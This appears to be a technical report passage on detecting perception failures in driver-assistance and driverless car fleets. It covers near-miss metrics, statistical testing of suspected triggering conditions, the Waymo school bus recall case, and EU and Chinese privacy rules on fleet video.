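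The fourth measure, hard braking, needs only the car's own speed. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) counts any deceleration stronger than 3 m/s² as hard braking.

A fixed TTC threshold works badly across speeds, because required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. The same 1.5 seconds can therefore describe a harmless moment or an unavoidable crash:

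| Closing speed | Gap at a TTC of 1.5 s | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 0.7 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 25 m/s | 37.5 m | 8.3 m/s² |

The last row is for the car approaching the backlit trailer at 90 km/h. If the car hasn't braked by the time TTC falls to the 1.5-second threshold, the 7 m/s² of braking assumed earlier can no longer prevent the crash. If the driver instead starts braking 80 metres away and stops 10 metres short, TTC never drops below about 2.1 seconds. A search based on the 1.5-second threshold would miss this event, but a search for hard braking would catch it, since the driver had to brake at about 4.5 m/s².

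More elaborate versions of TTC account for acceleration or predict the outlines of both road users in two dimensions. According to research that Salah and colleagues cite, one-dimensional TTC can be off by about 20 percent even when it is below 1.5 seconds. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that all versions derive their risk values from assumptions about motion, and that nobody has calibrated those values against actual collisions.

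### How well do near misses predict crashes?

Much of the evidence comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit cameras and sensors to volunteers' cars and record their everyday driving. In the early 2000s, Dingus, Klauer and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

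Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, tested whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. The factors that often contributed to crashes also tended to contribute to near-crashes. But when they pooled the two kinds of event, they consistently underestimated how much the factors raised risk. Because the bias was always in the same direction, they concluded that near-crashes are still useful when a study has too few crashes to analyse.

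A later analysis of the same data, using extreme value statistics, was much less favourable. It found a severe mismatch between near-crashes and crashes in which the recorded car ran into the one ahead, the type of collision most relevant to the trailer. This may be partly because researchers usually identify near-crashes by an evasive manoeuvre, so the sample favours drivers who noticed the danger, while many crashes involve drivers who did not. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supported using near-crashes in place of crashes only for events it rated as high or moderate severity.

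Crash records are also an imperfect measure. Guo (2010), in *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, notes that police reports cover only a small proportion of accidents, while a naturalistic study records everything, but only for volunteers.

Recent fleet studies have far larger samples but much less detail about each event. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and university researchers, compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes, covering about 166,000 road segments and 1.7 million crashes in California and Virginia. After adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes, segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the link was much stronger in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). If the study used natural logarithms, a segment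 with twice the hard-braking rate would have about 17 percent more crashes per mile in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California.

The braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from the preceding decade, so the study could capture only risks that persist at a location, such as a bad junction. One example is a freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers brake hard about 70 times as often as on the average California freeway and a crash has happened roughly every six weeks. Arora and Li say the results don't support conclusions about driving behaviour apart from location. A map of hard braking would therefore not reveal that a detector fails in low sun, but it could serve as a baseline. If assisted cars brake hard much more often than human-driven cars on the same stretch of road, the road alone does not explain the difference.

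Hard braking is also too common to serve as an upload trigger by itself. The study found an average of 0.003 events per mile on California freeways, or about 600 hard-braking events for every reported crash. At that rate, the million-car fleet in the earlier example, which drives 30 million miles a day, would send 90,000 clips a day. Regulators disagree about the value of such data. California's new rules call for hard-braking reports, while NHTSA has declined to collect near-miss data.

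### Estimating crashes that have not happened

Extreme value methods estimate how often crashes will occur from the most severe near misses, without using crash records. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes one version, called peaks over threshold. The analyst keeps only the encounters with a TTC below some threshold *u* and reverses the sign, so that worse events have larger values. The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tail of a dataset, and extends it to a TTC of zero, where the vehicles touch. The chance that a near miss turns into a crash is then

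*P* = (1 + *ξu*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* describes how widely the values spread beyond the threshold and *ξ* describes the shape of the tail. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*u*/*σ*). Suppose *u* is 1.5 seconds and *σ* is 0.3 seconds:

| Tail shape *ξ* | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Crashes per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 7 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 1 |
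| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 near misses to fit, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.1, so the data would be too imprecise to reliably distinguish neighbouring rows. The estimate depends mostly on a quantity that is very hard to measure, which is why *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) criticizes these methods for relying on strong assumptions about the tail. It adds that very many encounters with a TTC under 1.5 seconds end safely.

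Another version, block maxima, keeps the worst value from each block of time, such as an hour. Analysts then extrapolate the result to a much longer period, often from only a few hours or days of video, according to *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023). This works only if traffic in the longer period resembles the recorded traffic.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) names a further assumption, that the process varies smoothly enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. In return, analysts no longer need to assume a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. Smoothness is plausible for drivers who follow too closely, because a slightly later reaction produces a slightly closer call. It is less plausible for a missed trailer, because the car may stop with plenty of room if the driver notices the trailer and may hit it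 at full speed otherwise, with few close calls in between. If one near miss in 1,000 involves a missed object, the fitted curve will mostly reflect the other 999 and give almost no information about crashes caused by missed objects.

### Scoring perceived risk

Some researchers replace the simple measures with a score for how dangerous a scene would feel to a driver. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a zone ahead of the car where a driver would expect trouble, which grows with speed, and multiply it by a term that rises with the other vehicles' kinetic energy. They train a neural network to predict this score from the first part of a recording, so a developer can rank many scenes quickly.

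The ranking was tested on FLUID, a set of risk-labeled recordings from busy intersections. Time headway, one of the comparison measures, is the gap between two cars divided by the speed of the one behind. PODAR is an earlier risk model.

| Score | Chance of ranking a risky scene above a safe one | Risky scenes in the top 100 | Risky scenes in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 50.1% | 67% | 58.4% |
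| Required deceleration | 49.3% | 72% | 59.3% |
| Time headway | 67.6% | 98% | 73.2% |
| PODAR | 72.6% | 89% | 76.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 79.2% | 95% | 79.9% |

PET and required deceleration did no better than chance. Nearly 60 percent of their top 1,000 scenes were still risky, which suggests that more than half of all the scenes carried a risk label. In fleet recordings, where risky scenes are rare, precision would be far below 79.9 percent. Time headway, which takes one division to compute, did slightly better than the new score in the top 100.

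Xiong and colleagues also found that the reciprocal of TTC was zero in more than half of the scenes they compared, while their own score gave most of these scenes a nonzero risk. The score could therefore help find early warning signs. But like TTC and PET, it takes the positions of surrounding road users as input.

### A missed object produces no near miss

If a trailer is missing from the car's object list, the software has no gap or closing speed from which to compute time to collision (TTC), however close the car comes. A low number of near misses can therefore mean either good driving or poor perception. Suppose cars running two versions of the software each come within a second of hitting 100 pedestrians. One version detects 95 and logs 95 near misses, while the other detects 80 and logs 80, so the worse detector appears about 16 percent safer.

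Perception errors can also create false near misses. A bounding box placed a metre too far to the side can make a car in the next lane appear to be in the ego vehicle's lane, and a phantom object can produce a very low TTC on an open road.

A late detection leaves a partial trace in the log. If the detector first reports the trailer at 45 metres, the log goes straight from no TTC to 1.8 seconds. On a clear road, objects normally first appear at a long distance with a high TTC, so developers could search for objects whose first logged TTC is already low. The search would also return cars that cut in and people who step out from behind a van.

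Near misses are also difficult to track. Salah and colleagues report that tracks tend to break up or swap identities where two road users negotiate who goes first, so a system can score well on detection benchmarks and still lose the data needed to identify a near miss. Analysts filter out such noise, but a filter designed for traffic research can remove the errors that a perception developer is looking for. For example, SinD 2.0, a recent dataset, accepts a TTC value only if it stays valid for at least three consecutive frames, which would exclude a phantom detection that lasts one frame.

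### Recomputing the near miss from another view

Developers can compute the same measures from offboard labels and compare them with the car's log. For the trailer, the offboard track gives a TTC of 4 seconds at 100 metres, falling steadily, while the car's log contains nothing. Developers can also use these measures to rank the misses by danger. Missing the trailer on the hard shoulder is the same perception error, but that trailer is not in the car's path, so it has no two-dimensional TTC and reviewers can look at it later. Errors in the labels can hide a near miss or, where a track reaches too far back, create one that never happened.

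Other road users sometimes react to what the car missed. If three vehicles ahead swerve at the same spot and the object list contains nothing there, a tyre may be lying on the road. A pedestrian who jumps back or a driver behind who brakes sharply may be reacting to something unexpected the car did. But this only works if the car detects the person who reacts, and a parked trailer doesn't react. People also swerve around potholes, which the perception software may not be required to report.

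A sensor outside the car has a different line of sight from the car's own sensors. According to Salah and colleagues, a typical roadside lidar covers a full circle out to about 100 metres and is largely unaffected by light, though heavy rain, fog and snow shorten its range. Drones can see over obstructions, but they can fly only for short periods and move in the wind.

*SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used drones to record 22.8 hours of traffic at six signalised intersections in four Chinese cities, and extracted 32,682 events with a PET or TTC below 3 seconds, about one every 2.5 seconds. At such busy sites, a 3-second threshold clearly includes a lot of ordinary driving.

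The dataset's labels for possible causes are therefore more useful. A program found 1,286 scenes in which one road user blocks a car's line of sight to another, and the hidden one then crosses the car's path. In replay tests, a rule-based driving program collided in 3.0 percent of ordinary scenes, 30.3 percent of scenes selected for a low predicted time to collision (TTC) and 63.4 percent of scenes with a hidden road user. The other road users followed their recorded paths and could not avoid the simulated car, which probably inflates all three figures, but selecting scenes by cause still exposed failures more often than selecting them by TTC alone.

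The labels come from rules, and Li and colleagues have not yet checked the labels' precision and recall by hand. The labels describe only geometry, so glare or a pale trailer would not appear in them. The recordings show where a car's perception might fail, but to find out whether a particular car's perception did fail, a developer would have to match the outside recording with the log of a car that drove through. A clock error of a tenth of a second shifts a car at 90 km/h by 2.5 metres, enough to turn a safe pass into an apparent near miss. A fleet's cars also spend very little time within range of a roadside sensor that the developer can use.

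### Whose mistake was it?

Many near misses happen because someone else drove badly and have nothing to do with perception. To tell these from perception failures, a developer can compare when the other road user became visible with when the car first reported it. In each of the invented cases below, the car has a near miss or brakes hard.

| Event | When the object became visible | When the car reported it | Likely cause |
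|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in 12 metres ahead | Five seconds earlier, in the next lane | Five seconds earlier | The other driver |
| The backlit trailer | At 100 metres | At 45 metres, 2.2 seconds later | Perception |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | At 15 metres | 0.2 seconds later | The blocked view, and perhaps the car's speed |
| The car brakes on an empty road | Never | For half a second | A phantom object |

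If the car cutting in is 10 m/s slower, TTC is 1.2 seconds and required deceleration is 4.2 m/s² when it enters the lane. Better detection would not have helped, although better prediction of the lane change might have. For the trailer, the developer can confirm the cause as with takeovers, by rerunning the planner with the missing object added from 100 metres onward.

The car and another road user can both contribute to a near miss. If a cyclist runs a red light and the car detects the cyclist a second late, a police report would blame the cyclist, but the developer has still found a perception failure. Li and colleagues label rule-breaking separately from near misses, so an analyst can look up events that involve both. Their labelling rules flagged 25,966 violations, and they estimated a 41.7 percent rate of red-light running among cyclists and other non-motorised traffic at the Tianjin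 intersection. These figures depend on correctly matching each road user to a lane and a signal, but they are high enough that a developer who discarded every near miss in which someone else broke a rule would lose many of the scenes where late detection matters most.

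## How does a flagged clip become a named condition, and what have companies found?

When engineers trace a near miss to perception, they have evidence of one failure in one place. To name a triggering condition, they have to show which feature of the scene triggered the failure and that the same feature triggers failures elsewhere. They start with many clips of failures whose causes are unknown.

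### Sorting the heap

Engineers first remove duplicates. A car that passes the same steaming manhole on every commute may send 20 nearly identical clips. Software can find these by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images so that similar images get similar numbers. The usual measure for two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

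The cosine similarity of two clips equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction. A developer might treat clips with a similarity above 0.95 as copies and show reviewers only one of them. The times and places of the copies are still worth keeping, because failures at 40 different manholes are better evidence than repeated failures at the same manhole.

Next, software sorts the remaining clips into groups. A common algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each clip to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its clips, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The number of centres affects whether a rare condition gets its own group. In the earlier example, 24 clips of an unnamed condition arrived among 30,000 false ones. With 300 centres, the average group holds 100 clips, so the 24 would probably end up in a larger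 group such as night streets. Algorithms that link only very close neighbours can keep a small group separate, but they leave many clips ungrouped, which someone also has to review.

An embedding of the whole image mostly reflects road type, light and weather, rather than something small in the frame, such as a plume of steam. Engineers can instead embed only the patch where the error occurred, which they locate from the box around a phantom obstacle or the offboard label of an object the car missed.

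The largest groups often just contain what cars encounter most, so it is more useful to compare a group's share of the flagged clips with its share of a random sample of driving. For example, if wet roads make up 12 percent of flagged clips and 10 percent of all driving, their ratio is 1.2. If steam makes up 0.5 percent of flagged clips but only 0.025 percent of all driving, its ratio is 20, so reviewers should look at steam first. The comparison only works if cars also upload some clips at random.

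Once a reviewer has noticed an odd clip, engineers can search the archive for others like it. They can search by example, which ranks all clips by their similarity to that one, or type a phrase such as "steam rising from the road" if the embeddings come from a model trained on images with captions. A search by example works even when nobody has a name for what is odd, but it may return clips that are similar only because they show the same street or were recorded in the dark. Motional also computes hundreds of attributes for its recordings, such as each road user's type, speed, lane and distance from the car. Engineers can query this database for, say, every car that cut in at close range. These queries are precise, but they are limited to attributes that someone has already defined.

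### Testing a suspected condition

In a hypothetical case, reviewers notice several clips in which a car braked beside a steaming manhole although nothing was in its way. They suspect that the detector misclassifies steam as an obstacle. To test this, engineers need clips selected because they contain steam, whether or not the car made an error. They could collect these by sending the fleet a small steam classifier, using the approach in the Tesla patent.

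Steam from manholes is most visible on cold nights in city centres, conditions that may be hard for the detector even without steam. Engineers therefore match each of 400 steam clips with a clip without steam from the same road, at a similar hour and speed, in similar weather and with the same software version.

| Clips | Number | With a phantom obstacle | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 400 | 36 | 9% |
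| Matched, no steam | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Random sample of all driving | 40,000 | 80 | 0.2% |

Phantom obstacles are 45 times as common in the steam clips as in average driving, but only nine times as common as in the matched clips. The cold, dark streets account for the other factor of five. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ clips, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

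This comes to 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 11 points around the measured difference of 8.

That interval assumes 400 independent clips. If they come from 40 manholes with ten clips each, and results at the same manhole have a correlation *ρ* of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The 400 clips are then equivalent to about 108 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 2 and 14 points. It still excludes zero, but might not if the difference were smaller.

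Engineers should also run the test on clips other than those that suggested the idea. If they test 300 harmless features at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 15 will appear to cause errors by chance.

A matched comparison still can't separate steam from whatever comes with it, such as a wet patch around the manhole cover. Engineers can investigate this by editing the steam out of the 400 clips and rerunning the detector. Say 28 of the 36 phantom obstacles disappear, eight remain, and two new ones appear in clips that had none. McNemar's test, which uses only the clips whose result changed, gives

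(28 − 2)² / (28 + 2) = 22.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so steam does cause errors. But 10 of the edited clips (2.5 percent) still contain a phantom obstacle, compared with 1 percent of the matched clips. The wet patch may explain the difference, or the editing may have left marks that cause false detections. Running the same editing tool on plain road would help show which. In a car with lidar, engineers also have to remove the laser returns from the plume, or the data from the two sensors will conflict in the edited scene.

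Engineers can also add increasing amounts of steam to clean clips to find how dense it must be before the detector reports an obstacle. They should run the same test with car exhaust, dust and smoke. If these cause the same error, "steam from a manhole" is too narrow a name for the condition, and a car whose detector was retrained only on manhole steam may still brake for exhaust.

The condition's frequency has to come from the random sample. If ten of its 40,000 half-mile clips show steam, a car meets steam about once per 2,000 miles, though with only ten cases the true interval could be between 1,100 and 4,200 miles. At an error rate of 9 percent per encounter, a phantom obstacle appears about once per 22,000 miles, or about 1,350 times a day in a fleet that drives 30 million miles daily.

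Finally, engineers record the condition in terms that a test team can use. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes driving conditions in six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environment, and digital information. The manhole would go in the road furniture layer and the steam in the environment layer. The paper then combines these conditions with required behaviours, such as keeping a safe following distance, to produce families of test scenarios. Its 21 behaviours are illustrative and didn't come from field data, but the format suits a finding like this one. The record also needs the software version, because the next release may change the error rate.

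### What Tesla, Motional and others have published

Companies rarely publish this much about a condition. *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, from the electronics distributor Arrow, retells one of Tesla's best-known examples, which comes from its 2019 Autonomy Day. Tesla's software had reported bicycles in the middle of the road, very close to cars, and staff who checked the clips found that the cars were carrying the bicycles on racks. Tesla asked its fleet for more images of bicycles on or near cars, and people labelled whether each bicycle was on the road, behind a car or on its roof. Tesla then retrained the network and ran it in shadow mode to look for remaining errors.

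The condition is specific and the steps match the procedure above, but the account is second-hand and gives no error rates. Arrow also does not specify whether Tesla noticed the problem through shadow mode or because drivers intervened.

Two years later, at a 2021 computer vision conference, Karpathy reported that Tesla had developed 221 upload triggers, according to Su. He also described repeated rounds of shadow mode as Tesla prepared to drop radar from its cars. Each trigger is a way to flag a possible error, so 221 is not a count of the conditions Tesla found. The trigger that compares radar with camera can't run in a car without radar.

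When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, it encountered many people carrying surfboards, who were absent from its earlier recordings in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It uses offboard labels to find such gaps in a new city, then trains on the objects that the car missed. But Motional doesn't report that its cars missed people with surfboards, so on the published evidence, surfboards are only a potential triggering condition.

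By 2026, Motional had replaced manual mining with a machine-learning system called Omnitag, which searches audio, video and lidar recordings. Tech Brew reported in February 2026 that Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, estimated that less than 1 percent of the fleet's driving data was useful. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, told the same outlet that collecting edge cases one by one "doesn't work very well" because new ones keep turning up. He would rather build software that can reason about unfamiliar scenes. That may well be the right way to build a driving system, but a developer still needs named conditions to check whether the reasoning works.

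There is less public evidence from Chinese and European carmakers. BMW gives no figures for its fleet. Su writes that some Chinese carmakers claimed to use shadow mode but later admitted they had not "activated" the data they collected.

All of these accounts come from the companies or from people retelling what the companies presented. Companies have more reason to publish searches that worked than searches that failed, so the examples can show that the method sometimes finds something but not how often. To learn that, an outsider would need the number of suspected conditions tested and the error rates before and after each fix.

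### Stopped school buses, a condition that outsiders found

The best-documented recent case became public through television and school bus cameras. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and along its left side.

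WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired a video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and listed "Media Reports" as the prompt. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

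The news also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check recordings from its bus cameras, which film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that bus drivers had reported nothing (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The footage showed 20 violations since the first week of classes in August 2025. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026 and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

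A stop-arm camera is the kind of reference described in earlier sections as hard to get. It records a passing car regardless of what the car's software detected, and it covers the exact place where the failure matters.

Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), credits the company's own field monitoring with identifying the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The date is the same as in Atlanta, but the description differs, so these may be separate incidents. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and found a cause. It is unclear from the filing whether they would have started this analysis without the television report.

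### Was perception at fault?

According to Waymo, its cars detected the buses. Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the prediction software sometimes wrongly calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the planning software drove the car on.

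The cars failed because of the combination of a stopped bus, a rule about giving way and a new prediction method, so this case is closest to the unknown combinations described at the start. School buses were already a listed condition, and comparing the car's object list with offboard labels would have found nothing missing in such a clip.

Several facts don't fit that explanation well. Austin found violations from the first week of classes, weeks before most cars had the new release, and Atlanta's count goes back to May. An Austin school official told School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*) that some cars didn't stop at all, but the recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping.

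The cars also seem to have trouble reading the bus's signals. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The clearest evidence comes from 12 January 2026, when a car passed a bus after the remote agent's error mentioned earlier. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms in clear weather and daylight.

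The car's question suggests that its software had low confidence either that this was a school bus or that the lights were on, both of which are perception problems. The car was right to stop and ask, but the human's answer led to the violation. Prediction was probably the main fault in the autumn of 2025, with perception contributing by January. But the account of the autumn failures comes from Waymo, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, had not determined a probable cause when it published these findings.

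### Did the fix hold?

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way for a bus over staying stopped. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then, a lawyer for the Austin district had counted five violations after Waymo's 5 November letter reporting that the updates were in place. Some of those five may involve cars that had not yet received the update.

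That doesn't explain the violations in 2026. Besides the one on 12 January, the NTSB lists another on 14 January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says most of the reported incidents occurred after the fix. So the fix didn't end the behaviour, although it may have removed the one cause Waymo identified.

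Waymo says it has greatly improved and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations does not rule out violations, because a camera or an officer has to catch the car before a citation is issued. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the failure rate. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required the company to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's only public figure is that its cars handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week across the country. If that means 3,000 a week for 20 weeks, the 32 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta amount to about one in 1,900 encounters. If only a tenth of those encounters took place in the two districts that were counting violations, the rate there was about one in 190.

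Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers don't set a high standard here. Waymo may be right that its cars do better than people around school buses, but showing this would require counts of how often each group encounters a school bus.

### Restricting the cars while a fix is under way

A developer that has named a condition can keep its cars away from it until the software improves. Austin asked Waymo to do this by pausing service while children travel to and from school. Waymo declined, saying its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Philip Koopman, an independent safety researcher, asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use for suspending service when there is proof that its cars break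 traffic rules. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars.

Waymo did restrict its operations for two other conditions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company described cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. Perception had at least detected the hazard, and the failure was in the response. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a full remedy.

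The other condition was closed construction zones on freeways, which cars could enter and drive through at speed. Perception, or at least the software's understanding of the scene, was more clearly involved here, since according to NHTSA the planned remedy was to detect when a car is in such a zone and to avoid entering one. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return on 25 June. The Albanian news site Albeu reported in *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) that California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways that November, after cars had entered closed sections. If so, either the June update missed some kinds of closure or the ban was based on incidents from before the update. The report doesn't date the incidents.

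## What do privacy and data laws let companies collect?

Clips like those in the steam test also show whoever was on the street when the car passed. Privacy laws limit which of these clips a company may upload, how long it may keep them, and in which countries its engineers may view them. These limits partly determine which triggering conditions a search can find.

### Why road video is personal data

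The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who can be identified, either directly or by combining it with other data. A clear face can identify a pedestrian, a number plate leads to a car's owner through the vehicle register, and a house front with coordinates gives an address. The GDPR also covers data about the driver. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, counts even tyre pressure as personal data if it can be linked to a person, for example through the vehicle identification number (*Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles*, 2021).

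A driver's location history reveals more than most single images. A month of trips shows where the driver lives and works, and the EDPB points out that it may also reveal their religion or sexual orientation. Fleet cars record less about the movements of people outside them, but a large fleet passes the same streets every day, so a company could reconstruct some of another car's movements by searching its recordings for the number plate.

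### What EU law requires towards drivers

Under the ePrivacy Directive, a connected car is "terminal equipment", like a smartphone. A company needs the user's consent before it reads data stored in the car, unless it strictly needs the data for a service that the user has explicitly requested. The EDPB gives satellite navigation as an example of such a service. Uploading a clip to improve a future detector probably doesn't qualify, because the car can complete its trip without the upload.

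The EDPB wants consent for each purpose, separate from the contract to buy the car, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company must ask again before using the data for a new purpose. This complicates the search for unknown triggering conditions, because a clip that an owner agreed to send for a crash investigation may show an unrelated perception failure. A developer could ask from the start for consent to find and fix perception errors, which may be specific enough even though nobody knows the errors yet. But people who borrow, rent or later buy the car may never see the request, and the EDPB acknowledges that valid consent is hard to get from them.

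Stricter rules apply to recordings that reveal offences. The EDPB's examples are data showing a car crossing a white line and data combining a car's speed with its precise location. It says companies may not process such data outside the vehicle, with some exceptions such as accident research. Takeover clips often contain both kinds of data.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people who own or lease a connected product the right to obtain the data it generates and share them with others. The manufacturer may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user. The user's right covers data that the manufacturer can readily obtain, so it probably doesn't cover frames that a ring buffer overwrites within seconds.

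### What it requires towards passers-by

Companies cannot ask for consent from every pedestrian their cars drive past, so they usually rely on another legal ground in the GDPR, legitimate interest. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), a company must show that it has a defined interest, that it needs the data for that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

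Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) covers the company's own test cars, which carry markings. Tesla bases the recordings on its legitimate interest in developing driver assistance and adds that they serve road safety. It lists the rights of people who were filmed, such as access, deletion and objection, but says that it does not collect the data in a way that identifies individuals and that these rights "may therefore be limited". The GDPR relaxes some of these rights when a company cannot tell whose data it holds. To use them in practice, a person would have to know which car filmed them and when, which is possible with a marked test car but very hard with a customer's car, which looks like any other.

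The EDPB's guidelines mention people who pass by the cameras, but leave the filming of public places to each member state's law. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), an industry association, had complained that the draft mostly repeated general GDPR concepts without applying them to vehicles. The complaint still holds for road video, the data developers need most, because the final version gives no common European guidance on it.

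### The proposed clause on AI training

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR to name legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data for AI. The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The member states' negotiators moved the clause to a non-binding recital in May 2026 and restored it in September as Article 88 bis. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the governments agreed their common position on 21 October. The proposal is not yet law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council.

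The clause would leave the three-part test in place, so Max Schrems, who chairs the privacy group noyb, overstates its effect when he tells Cybernews in *EU AI data plan could open Europeans' data to Big Tech* that it would let large companies use all the data they hold "with almost no limits". The EDPB had also already accepted, in a 2024 opinion, that legitimate interest can support AI training after a case-by-case assessment. European Law Blog objects more narrowly that lawmakers would settle in advance part of what each company now has to prove.

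For fleet video, the clause would mainly strengthen the position companies already take towards passers-by. It would do less for clips from customers' cars, because the consent requirement there comes from the ePrivacy Directive, and the EDPB holds that companies can't use the GDPR to get around it. The governments also want more exceptions to that requirement, for example to keep a device secure, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026). It seems doubtful that searching for missed trailers would qualify.

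### What may leave China

China's rules focus more on where the recordings go. A regulation in force since October 2021 requires companies to store "important data" in China and pass a government security assessment before sending them abroad (Pillsbury, *China regulation on automobile data security*). Important data include video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. In early 2026, eight Chinese authorities published guidelines with numerical thresholds. *行稳致远* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, explains them in detail. The last column applies the thresholds to the invented fleet of a million cars that uploads 30,000 half-minute clips a day, assuming it drives in China.

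| Outside data that can count as important | Threshold | When the fleet reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 32 pixels on the shorter side | With the first close pedestrian |
| Number plates | 16 pixels on the shorter side | With the first close car |
| Raw video | 2,000 hours | After 8 days |
| Original images | 10 million | After 11 days, at one frame per second |
| Sensor and training data | Collected by 100,000 vehicles | After about 4 days |

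Selecting clips more strictly may not help, because the video and image thresholds in China's export guidelines also cover material generated from the recordings. The guidelines include "algorithm feature data" as a category, so a company that exports embeddings instead of clips may still need an assessment. Recordings of the police response to a traffic accident can count as important data at any volume. Records of pedal and steering inputs used to train driving software can too, if the company combines them with images of the vehicle's surroundings and the result reveals sensitive places or local economic activity, as Huld explains in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*. Shadow mode and takeover analysis both depend on combining these inputs with such images.

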